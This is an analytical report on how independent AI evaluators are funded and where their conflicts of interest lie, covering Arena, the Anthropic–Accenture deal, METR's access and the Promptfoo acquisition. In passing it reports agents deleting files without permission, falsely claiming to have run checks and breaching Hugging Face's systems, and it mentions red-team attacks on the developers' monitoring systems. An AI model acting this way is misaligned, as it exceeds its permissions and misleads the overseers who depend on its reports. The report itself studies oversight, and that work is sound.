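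Arena's income is less secure than its annual rate of $100 million suggests. That rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year, and amounts to about $8.3 million a month. The Next Web reports that Arena's customers pay for what they use rather than subscribing. Sacra, which researches private companies, adds that Arena's growth therefore depends on how actively AI developers are testing and releasing models. A monitor also needs money when few models are being released, because a developer might then change a model without announcing a new one.

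Not every evaluator can copy Arena. Its rival Yupp, which also asked the public to compare models, shut down in March 2026 after raising $33 million. A ranking with more voters is more useful to developers, and developers' interest makes it better known, so the biggest platform has a large advantage.

### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper, accused Arena of letting private testing distort the public ranking. A developer could enter many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels, see all the scores, and publish only the best version. The researchers identified 27 such versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and none from academic laboratories. Some of the researchers disclosed that they had entered models made by Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticised.

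The best of many scores tends to be too high, even if the versions are equally good, because each score contains some luck. If ten identical versions have scores with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

The researchers' simulation estimated that testing ten versions would gain a developer around 100 points. Arena replied that this number came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It estimated that a developer testing 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink towards zero as new visitors voted. An 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of contests, so the distortion is small on Arena's figures. Arena also denied favouring big companies, saying that any developer could test several versions if capacity allowed and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

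Arena has the stronger argument about luck, since new votes gradually correct a lucky score. But versions of a model can also differ in how well they suit Arena's voters, and that advantage lasts. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That depends on how well the voters judge. People can prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and in July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that considers factual accuracy as well as votes.

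Willison thought Arena's first response missed the most interesting criticism, that developers could withdraw weak versions without publishing their scores. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still let developers test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. If a developer later releases a version it tested this way, Arena labels the score preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This deals with most of the statistical problem, but developers can keep the scores of withdrawn versions secret.

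Developers pay Arena to test unfinished models privately, and that income helps fund its free ranking. They would probably pay less if Arena published every bad result, so donors who want those results made public may have to pay for comparable tests themselves.

### What buyers want, and what they leave out

Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told reporters that the company competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply human feedback for training models. The Next Web concludes that evaluating AI may be nearly as lucrative as building it, but much of this money could also be seen as part of the cost of building it. Arena also gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models to help improve them. A developer will pay well for evidence about which behaviour makes its product more popular, but may not want to buy evidence that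 the product is dangerous.

Business users have different needs. A law firm wants to know whether a model misreads contracts like its own. It may also want the answer within a day of a new release, or a certificate to reassure its clients. Sacra's *Design Arena high-margin data products* describes two companies in this market. Vals AI sells customised tests for work in law and finance, which require expensive specialists and human reviewers. Design Arena can sell much the same benchmark products to many customers. Sacra sees one of Design Arena's best opportunities in regression tracking, which means checking whether a new version of a model has become worse at something. That would be close to continuous monitoring, at least for the tasks that customers pay to track.

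Like the bank in the earlier example, the law firm has little reason to pay for tests of harms to other people, such as tests of whether a model would help a stranger make a weapon. A certificate does not solve this, because the firm may settle for the cheapest one its clients accept.

For a long time, public scoreboards had no standard figure for whether a model would lie or cheat. *The missing column*, a commentary from May 2026, complained that developers launched models with nearly identical sets of ability scores, while buyers could find no such figure. It pointed out that ordinary users should care too, since a coding agent may lie about whether a test passed.

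Arena partly filled the gap on October 8, 2026, with its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which agents worked for real users. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored among the highest, and Arena found that alignment was improving from one generation of models to the next. It also found agents that deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

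The Index is the best evidence that sales can pay for measurements of dishonesty as well as ability. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 a run, 90,000 agent runs would cost an evaluator about $166,000. Arena's visitors generate runs by using the site, which recorded 128,244 agent sessions in one week. If the Index's sessions were spread evenly across models, each model had about 3,300, not far short of the 4,000 needed to detect a rise in bad behaviour from 0.4% to 0.9%. Models are also less likely to classify a session as a test when a real person is asking for real work.

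But an evaluator can't choose what real people ask for. Writing code made up 17.5% of the tasks in that week, and research, planning and work with images or video made up about 10% each. Few visitors will give an agent an opportunity to sabotage a safety experiment. Visitors' requests also change over time, so a higher rate of deleted files might mean only that more people were asking for help with their files. To tell whether the agents' behaviour had changed, Arena would have to compare similar tasks, or repeat a fixed set as other evaluators do.

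Old models are also less useful for ranking than for monitoring. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says the company can retire a model when a newer one in the same series appears. This suits visitors who want to try the latest models, but a hospital or bank may keep using the older one for another year, and Arena would not record changes to it during that time.

### The case for testing in-house

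Some companies may not need to buy evaluations. Wang (2026), in *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*, presents in-house evaluation as a new competitive advantage. A company that builds products on other firms' models has good reasons to do its own testing. It knows which mistakes would cost it money, it can test with confidential documents that it would never send to an outsider, and it can run the tests the day a model changes.

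A company could test a model on its own past cases for about $20,000 a year, half the price of the $40,000 subscription in the earlier example of a shared database. Running 300 cases a week at a cent each would cost $156 a year, and the rest would pay for a tenth of the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year. The company would also get answers about its own work, which the database might not provide.

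However, the results of in-house testing stay inside the company. Ten companies that test the same model may all find the same fault, but a customer or a court will learn of it only if one of them discloses it. In-house testing can also take away the customers that an outside evaluator depends on. If four of the ten subscribers to the earlier $400,000 record switched to in-house testing, the other six would no longer find the record worth paying for. In-house tests are a good substitute for advice on which model to buy, but they add little to the public evidence about how models behave.

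### Comparing the sources of money

| Source | Stability | Scale | What it tends to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation grants | Fixed terms and uncertain renewal | $200,000 for Apart Research's project; $71 million in commitments to METR | Severe or rare harms that worry donors, with more for new tests than for upkeep |
| Work for public authorities | Tied to laws and deadlines | Sometimes small enough to need charitable money, as at the EU AI Office | Behaviour that the law addresses, such as manipulation |
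| Consulting by nonprofits | Varies with clients' demand | $11 million in sales to fund $2.2 million of monitoring, at a 20% margin | Clients' questions first, then public research |
| Private tests for AI developers | Rises and falls with model releases | $100 million a year at Arena's mid-2026 rate | New models and popular tasks |
| Tests for business users | Steady under a subscription, but customers can move in-house | Limited by the cost of specialists, unless customers share the same tests | The buyer's own tasks |
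| Venture capital | Lasts until investors lose patience | $200 million in one round for Arena; $33 million in total for Yupp | Whatever the company expects to sell |

Apart from one-off investment, sales are the largest source of money in the table, but grants are the most likely to fund monitoring of behaviour that no customer will pay to watch. An evaluator with both could sensibly use a five-year grant for the $1 million staff cost in the worked budget, which has to be met every year, and sales for the $1.2 million testing bill, which is easier to cut. If sales fell by two-thirds in a year with few releases, the evaluator could test quarterly instead of monthly, at a cost of $400,000. It would still have an unbroken record, though it would take longer to notice a change. The grant should also pay for tests for sabotage and other harms to outsiders, because they would be the first to be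 cut if they depended on customers.

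## What happens when the evaluated company pays

Frontier developers have far more money than the foundations and customers that support evaluators today. They also have a reason to fund evaluations, since a good outside report can reassure governments, customers and investors. Economists call it issuer-pays when the assessed party chooses and pays its assessor, a name taken from the bond market, where the company that issues a bond pays an agency to rate it. This arrangement raises money quickly but gives the assessor a reason to please the company.

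### When leniency pays

An evaluator that finds something bad can report it in full or soften it. A harsh report may cost it the client, while a soft one may cost it its reputation if the truth comes out. If the evaluator cares only about money, it gains from leniency when

k × F × T > q × R

Here F is the annual fee, T is the number of years the evaluator expects to receive it, and k is the chance that a harsh report ends the contract. The chance that someone exposes a lenient report is q, and exposure would cost R.

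Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $2 million a year, the evaluator expects five more years of fees, and a harsh report has a 50% chance of ending them. A harsh report then costs the evaluator an expected $5 million (0.5 × $2 million × 5). If the evaluator softens the report and is caught, it loses $20 million in business. With a 10% chance of being caught, the expected loss is $2 million, so the evaluator comes out $3 million ahead by softening the report. It does better by reporting honestly only if the chance of being caught is above 25%; at 30%, for example, the expected loss from softening is $6 million.

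The fee overstates the loss for an evaluator that can easily find other work. If it keeps 20% of its fees as profit and can move its staff to another client straight away, it has only $1 million at stake, and a 5% chance of exposure is enough to offset that. A small evaluator that would have to close without its main client has much more to lose than $5 million. The cost of exposure also depends on who the other clients are, because a record of leniency will drive away developers that want an honest assessment but may attract those that want a flattering one.

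The chance that a lenient evaluation will be exposed depends on the kind of work. If an evaluator tests a public endpoint and reports that the model deceives users 2% of the time, a competitor can buy access and repeat the test. An embedded evaluator relies on documents and conversations that few outsiders will see. Cotra points out that it is even hard to tell whether a company's models have simply learned in training to do well on alignment tests. An embedded evaluator who gives the company the benefit of the doubt is therefore unlikely to be proved wrong.

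Evaluators can also be lenient without meaning to. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) warned about conflicts of interest at private evaluators such as Scale AI, which also sells training data to AI developers, and argued that bias can arise even when an evaluator acts in good faith. Any long assessment involves many small decisions about which tests to run, which odd results to pursue and how strongly to word a sentence. An evaluator who hopes to keep a client may decide most of the doubtful cases in the client's favour without noticing.

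### Credit ratings before 2008

For most of the 20th century, investors paid for bond ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. One common explanation is that cheap photocopying let investors read the ratings without paying. Evaluators face the same free-riding problem when they try to sell their results.

The four-year gap between the two switches let economists test whether who pays affects ratings. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose to match, but only for bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, where S&P had more to gain from being generous. This is strong evidence that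 S&P's ratings responded to who paid, although it doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, since S&P may have been too strict when investors were paying.

The damage from inflated ratings became clear in the financial crisis. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), Moody's gave its top triple-A rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006. A few banks arranged many of these securities and could take their next deal to another rating agency, so Moody's had reason to keep each bank as a client.

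But the fees did not cause all of this. The agencies also underestimated how many mortgages would fail together if house prices fell across the whole country, and an agency working for investors could have made the same mistake. The 83% measures how bad the ratings were, but nobody knows how much more accurate they would have been if investors had paid.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models these incentives mathematically. A rating agency gets private information about an investment and offers the issuer a rating, which the issuer pays for only if it chooses to have the rating published. Some investors trust ratings completely, while others allow for the agency's incentives. If the agency gives a bad investment a good rating and the investment fails, the agency loses future profits. It inflates the rating when the fee is larger than the expected loss of those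 profits.

In this model, agencies rate less honestly during booms. Fewer bad investments fail, so an agency is less likely to be caught, and investors are more trusting, which makes a good rating more valuable to the issuer. The same could happen with AI. After several years without a disaster, an evaluator would have less reason to fear that events will show its report was too lenient.

In the model, competition between agencies can also make things worse, because an issuer can approach several agencies and publish only the best rating. If two honest agencies each have a 20% chance of mistakenly approving a bad bond, and their mistakes are independent, the issuer has a 36% chance of getting at least one approval. A developer with several evaluators could do the same if it could choose which reports to publish.

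Bolton and colleagues propose making the issuer pay up front, whatever the rating, and requiring publication of every rating it requests. The up-front fee removes the agency's reason to inflate the current rating, and compulsory publication stops the issuer from hiding bad ones. But an agency that hopes for next year's fee would still have some reason to be lenient.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

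The best experimental evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. State rules required many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's environmental regulator, in which 233 of 473 factories were randomly assigned to a new system and the rest stayed under the old one.

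Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians rechecked a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

To check the audits, the researchers sent technicians to measure emissions at factories in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the readings typically vary). The dirtiest factories accounted for most of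 the reduction.

Because the researchers chose the factories at random, the reforms almost certainly caused the improvement. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so hiring better auditors was not the only reason for the improvement.

The Gujarat experiment can't show which reform did the most good, or that pooled money works on its own, because three of the four reforms began together. Random assignment stops a factory from punishing an auditor by hiring someone else, so it lowers k, the chance that a harsh report costs the auditor future fees. The central pool stops the factory from withholding payment. Rechecking raises q, the chance of exposure. In the earlier example, raising q from 10% to 30% would be enough to make honest reporting more profitable, even if the developer still chose and paid the evaluator.

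Rechecking also worked because a second technician could measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. Monitoring an endpoint with a fixed set of tests is fairly similar, since another evaluator can run the tests again. But a large part of embedded evaluators' work is judging whether a developer's safety procedures are adequate, and those judgments are much harder to recheck.

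### Anthropic and Accenture

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would evaluate its frontier models. Faculty, a London AI firm that Accenture bought in January, will do the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty's staff will try to make the models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Embedded evaluators should also be able to observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them, talk to employees and report incidents.

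Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity for this work over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each. How much Anthropic will pay Accenture is less clear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, describes the $1 billion as money that Anthropic is paying Accenture, but Anthropic calls it an investment in capacity, which could also include its own staff, tools and computing. Both companies also say they "expect" to invest the money, which is weaker than a binding promise.

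Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company will pay for the work directly. Anthropic admits that this is not ideal and thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or the government, but neither source of funding exists yet. There are also no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

Accenture's ties to Anthropic go beyond the fee. In December 2025, the two companies formed a joint business group to help other companies adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use it. Stanciuc adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Accenture therefore buys Claude, earns money by helping others use it, and now assesses whether it is safe, so a damaging report could hurt its own sales.

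Accenture does not depend on Anthropic alone. BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) reports that the agreement came a week after a similar one with OpenAI, under which Accenture would train its staff on ChatGPT Enterprise. Working with both companies makes it easier for Accenture to survive losing one, but it also gives Accenture a stake in the success of the whole industry. The open letter on embedded evaluators, which came out on the same day as the Accenture announcement, would bar evaluators that do other significant business with frontier developers, a condition Accenture would almost certainly fail.

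An evaluator's size affects whether honesty is in its financial interest. Suppose, with invented figures, that Accenture makes $100 million a year in profit from helping clients use Claude, and that a harsh report would cut this by 10% for five years, a total loss of $50 million. With a 10% chance that a softened report would be exposed, Accenture would still do better to be honest if the scandal would cost it more than $500 million. That is less than 1% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, and a scandal over a dangerous model could easily cost that much.

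However, the people who write a report may weigh these costs differently from the company as a whole. A manager who loses the Anthropic account bears much of the loss personally, while the damage from a scandal falls on everyone at Accenture. Something like this happened at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, which together made up well under 1% of Andersen's revenue. Andersen still approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and it collapsed in 2002 after the fraud came to light. Accenture was once the consulting side of the same group but had separated from it before the scandal.

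Accenture's shares rose 7% after the new agreement was announced, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026). Investors evidently expected evaluation to be good business, and for the same reason Accenture would not want to lose the client.

### What the evaluators can see and publish

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and a place to work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can still require METR to remove some sensitive information. METR takes no money from Anthropic, so this arrangement is much closer than Accenture's to meeting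 Anthropic's own criterion that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate.

OpenAI moved more slowly. On September 12, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish their findings. Ten days later, the company announced that it would let outsiders assess models during training. Constantin notes that the announcement named no partners, set no terms of access, and offered office access only as a possibility for the most sensitive work. OpenAI was in talks with METR and Redwood Research, which had both investigated a breach of Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's models. It reached agreements with Apollo Research and Transluce in November.

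While the companies were making these promises, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters investigation based on accounts from two people who knew about the talks. Both companies held this position until at least October 5 because they feared that evaluators working inside their offices might take trade secrets to competitors. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

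Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It said it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts. Two anonymous sources are weak evidence, but Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it can approve some evaluators' reports. If it treats Accenture as a new firm, it will both pay for Accenture's reports and decide whether they are ready to publish.

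The negotiators also discussed having company staff watch the evaluators, and banning evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Their presence could make employees less willing to speak frankly. The ban would protect trade secrets, but if it applied to whole organisations, it would also make each evaluator more dependent on a single developer. An evaluator with one $2 million contract loses all its income when that client leaves, instead of the half it would lose if it had a second contract of the same size.

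METR's reports from 2026 show how such terms worked in practice.

| Work | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of four developers, February–March | Redact non-public information or withdraw without any public notice | Companies removed some supporting details that METR did not consider important enough to flag |
| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment, October | Redact anything or block publication | No redactions and only minor changes |
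| Assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, November | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose this | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked the whole October review, because they had begun work under its older terms. Surprisingly, Anthropic removed nothing from that review but a great deal from the November assessment, which had more generous terms.

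The likely reason is that the November team had seen far more confidential material, so there was more to remove. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and describe their review as fairly lightweight. Few redactions can therefore mean that the evaluator had little access, and should not alone count as a sign of openness. The right to block publication can also influence a draft even if the company never uses it, because evaluators may leave out anything they expect the company to reject.

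Access did allow METR to give the public information that was otherwise unavailable. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

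METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set to give early warning of danger. An evaluator determined to please Anthropic could easily have left out the second finding.

### Are the developers right to pay?

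The developers' best argument is that nobody else is ready to provide money on this scale. METR secured $71 million in commitments, a great deal for a nonprofit evaluator, but Anthropic expects to invest nearly three times as much every year. Accenture can also recruit and train staff much faster than an organisation of about 35 people. If Anthropic waited for a pooled fund, it might train several generations of models before an evaluator was in place. It had also signed an accord with the White House in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

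The other main argument for letting companies choose and pay their evaluators is confidentiality. Anthropic says that some of the evidence about its safety could help malicious actors, and that details of its training and computing power are commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their reasoning and conclusions. This is better than keeping the evidence entirely private. Confidentiality is a reasonable argument for some redactions, but it has no bearing on who should choose or pay the evaluator, because a government-funded evaluator could sign the same confidentiality agreement.

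Until a pooled fund exists, Anthropic has a good reason to pay the evaluator itself, but it could do so in a way that gives the evaluator more independence. If it paid all five years' fees in advance and could not reclaim them, the evaluator would no longer risk losing the $5 million in the earlier example by writing a harsh report. The evaluator would still hope for a second contract, but that incentive is weaker because the contract is years away. Anthropic could also promise to publish every report, so that it could not hide the worst one. As far as is publicly known, it has made neither commitment to Accenture.

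Critics worry most about repeat business and the company's power to end access. METR's *Updates* lists six pieces of work on Anthropic and two on OpenAI between March and November 2026. In two of the eight, evaluators spent three weeks attacking the companies' systems for monitoring their own agents, and both exercises exposed new weaknesses. Repeated work makes evaluators better at their job because they learn how a company's systems operate and what to ask for, but it also gives them more to lose if the company stops inviting them.

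### Access as a form of payment

METR's account of its assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 is the clearest evidence that a company can influence an evaluator it does not pay. METR wrote that it needed strong working relationships with the companies, and that this affected the project's design and some decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite safety comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment.

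Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is often good practice. But METR connected these decisions to its relationships with the companies, and readers can't tell whether it would also have left out an equally weak claim in a company's favour. METR stands by its conclusions. It deserves credit for disclosing this, and for securing agreements that did not let the companies approve the final report.

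Its decision to let companies withdraw silently is a bigger problem. Suppose five companies join an assessment, and one leaves after seeing a draft full of bad findings. The public would read about the other four without knowing that a fifth had taken part. This has the same effect as an issuer hiding a bad credit rating, even though no company has paid.

Access works like a fee because it is valuable to the evaluator and the company can withdraw it. The evaluator may receive free tokens, which METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Access can also help it attract donors and recruit staff who want to work on the most advanced models, and it gives the evaluator's reports more weight. Suppose access saves an evaluator $1 million a year in API fees and brings in another $1 million a year in donations. A harsh report with a 50% chance of ending that access for five years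 has an expected cost of $5 million, the same as in the example of the $2 million fee.

An evaluator that the developer doesn't pay is still in a stronger position than a paid one. Some donors might give more after a brave report, so the evaluator might not lose all the money in this example if it lost access. METR could go on paying its staff even if every developer cut off its access. A company that cut off a respected evaluator after a critical report would also look as if it had something to hide, which would embarrass a developer that has publicly promised independent scrutiny.

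An evaluator with savings still depends on the company for access to an unreleased model, because access can't be stored up in advance. A reader commented under METR's report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That imbalance would remain even if a pooled fund paid everyone's salaries, as long as the company could still decide which evaluators get access.

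An evaluator that monitors public endpoints has less to fear if the developer cuts it off, because other evaluators can run the same tests and the public can see that something is wrong. Such an evaluator would miss the evidence that METR found inside Anthropic, but it could publish everything it found without anyone's permission.

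## What happens to small evaluators when large developers enter

An evaluator can test public endpoints without anyone's permission, but it still needs customers, donors and staff. A frontier developer can draw all three away without intending harm, simply by offering a cheap product or a good salary. The damage depends partly on how the developer enters the market.

### Five ways to enter

A developer can buy a company that makes testing tools, as OpenAI did with Promptfoo in 2026. Users of those tools then depend on the developer, and many of them are testing its models.

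Large developers can also give tools away. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free program for auditing models. The user describes a situation in ordinary language, one AI model acts it out with the model under test, and another scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 of these descriptions. Users still have to pay for tokens. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 a run, one pass through 111 situations would cost about $204 per model, excluding the cost of having people read the transcripts.

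Some developers publish their own records of how their models behave. OpenAI has run a Safety Evaluations Hub since May 2025, with scores for how often its models refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Readers who want only a score may not consult an independent evaluator.

A developer can finance a large contractor, as Anthropic is doing with Accenture, or hire evaluators' staff. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had hired the founders and most of the team of Humanloop, which made evaluation software, without buying the company's assets. Humanloop closed its service soon afterwards.

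### Promptfoo before the sale

Promptfoo is the best-documented case of a frontier developer buying a testing company. Ian Webster started Promptfoo in his spare time while leading language-model engineering at the chat company Discord, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. He and Michael D'Angelo turned it into a company in 2024.

A Promptfoo user writes a file listing prompts, the models to test and the criteria for a good answer. The program sends the prompts, scores the answers and shows the models side by side. It also does red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) mentions that users can also compare a model's outputs before and after an update. A continuous monitor does much the same, but Promptfoo's customers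 mostly test their own applications and keep the results to themselves.

By the time of the sale, more than 350,000 developers had used the program and 130,000 were using it each month, according to Webster and D'Angelo's *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. Promptfoo had 23 staff, and teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on its program.

Most of those users probably paid nothing. In July 2025, the company counted just over 30 Fortune 500 companies running its paid platform. The two figures are eight months apart, so some of the difference may be due to growth. Investors had put in about $23 million and would eventually have wanted either much higher sales or a buyer.

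### Promptfoo since the sale

OpenAI (2026) announced its purchase of Promptfoo on March 9 without disclosing the price. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source project, and Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep serving existing customers and supporting many providers' models, but none of them said for how long.

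So far, OpenAI seems to have kept Promptfoo open source and compatible with rival models. Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI, but it still has the MIT licence, under which anyone may copy, change and sell the code. It still compares rival models, and it names both OpenAI and Anthropic as users. Promptfoo's *Anthropic* documentation lists Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released only on November 9, and Promptfoo's *Google Vertex* documentation covers Google's Gemini 4.

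Outside interest has not collapsed either. The Next Web counted about 248 contributors to the code in March, and Cankurt's review *Promptfoo*, updated in November, counted 394. The increase is weak evidence, because a count of everyone who has ever contributed cannot fall, and some of the new contributors may work for OpenAI. Cankurt still calls the project's future unclear. The monthly highlights in Promptfoo's *Release Notes* stop at January 2026, but the full history is on the code-sharing site GitHub, so someone may simply have stopped writing summaries.

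OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep supporting its rivals' models. Many companies use models from several developers, and a testing tool that worked only with OpenAI's would be of little use to them. If OpenAI dropped support for Claude, users could take the existing code and maintain their own version. If 125 companies shared the cost of two engineers at $200,000 a year each, each company would pay $3,200 a year. But free riding could stop them from organising this.

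An independent evaluator's more immediate concern is where its data goes. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* explains that ordinary tests run on the user's own machine. In red teaming, however, Promptfoo's servers write the attacks and grade the results if the user has set up neither an OpenAI key nor a ChatGPT login. Those servers receive the prompt, the tested model's response and the grading criteria. An evaluator that tested Claude this way would send its questions and Claude's answers to a company OpenAI owns.

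Adding an OpenAI key sends the grading through the evaluator's own OpenAI account instead, which does little to solve the problem. The evaluator can choose another company's model as the grader, or run one itself. But some of the attacks, including those for harmful content and bias, need Promptfoo's servers unless the evaluator buys the version for private networks. An evaluator that wants to keep its questions secret from developers would have to read these instructions carefully.

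### OpenAI closes its own product

Companies sometimes buy a competitor to shut it down. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, studied pharmaceutical companies that bought smaller firms with drugs in development. They estimated that 5.3–7.4% of the purchases were meant to stop a drug that would have competed with one of the buyer's own.

OpenAI, by contrast, announced on June 3, 2026 that it would close its own testing product, Evals, and recommended Promptfoo in its place. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing evaluations would become read-only on October 31, and the product would shut down on November 30. Evals could also test other companies' models, as OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* shows, so customers were swapping one cross-provider tool for another.

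OpenAI's guide (2026) tells users who are moving to Promptfoo to copy their prompts, test cases and scoring rules into a Promptfoo file by hand. One user, cboisen, in *Deprecation notice*, had looked for an export button but could not find one. Promptfoo keeps its new results separate from the old ones. OpenAI warns that some scores may not match across the two systems and advises users to check any AI grader they have rebuilt before relying on it.

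For a continuous monitor, the most damaging part would be the difficulty of comparing results from the two tools. If Evals had measured a model's deception rate at 4% and Promptfoo then measured it at 6%, the monitor could not tell whether the model had changed or only the grader. To find out, it would have to run both tools on the same model during the five months before Evals became read-only. A monitor that missed this window could keep its old results but would not know how to compare them with the new ones. This can happen with any supplier's software, though an open licence at least lets the monitor keep running an old version.

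### CrowdStrike's purchases

Some large buyers are not frontier developers. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike announced on November 2, 2026, that it would buy Fiddler and Dreadnode. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal figures of $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode, which CrowdStrike has not confirmed.

Fiddler's software monitors AI agents while they are running. It traces their decisions, flags invented answers and changes in behaviour, and keeps records for auditors. CrowdStrike will rename it Falcon Observe and sell it as part of its security platform. Dreadnode's software uses more than 100 known attack methods to test models and agents before a company deploys them. CrowdStrike expects to complete both purchases in the quarter ending in January 2027.

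CrowdStrike earns its money from security, so it has less reason than OpenAI to want a particular developer's model to look good. But *CrowdStrike's 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the company has its own SafeMind models for defending against cyberattacks and expects the purchases to improve them. If Dreadnode's software ever tested SafeMind against a competitor's model, CrowdStrike would have the same conflict of interest that OpenAI has with Promptfoo.

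Fiddler and Dreadnode were doing little of the monitoring that the public lacks. Their customers wanted to secure and supervise their own agents, and those customers own the resulting records. The purchases matter to small evaluators mainly because CrowdStrike can now add testing to its existing customer contracts, while an evaluator that sells only tests has to win new ones.

### The argument that entry drives small evaluators out

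The pessimistic argument has four premises:

1. The developer's product is a substitute for what small evaluators sell.
2. It is cheaper.
3. Buyers will not pay extra for neutrality.
4. Developers' hiring makes evaluators' staff more expensive.

If all four are true, small evaluators lose sales while their costs rise, and many of them close.

Two products are substitutes if a fall in the price of one reduces demand for the other, and complements if it increases that demand. Promptfoo is a substitute for other companies' testing software. For an evaluator that sells findings, it is closer to a complement, because it makes the findings cheaper to produce. Britain's AISI, for instance, used an early version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A customer who just wants to choose a model can use a developer's published scores instead of an outsider's, but those scores can't replace an outside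 opinion on whether they are true. The first premise therefore holds for companies that sell tools but not for evaluators that sell judgements about developers.

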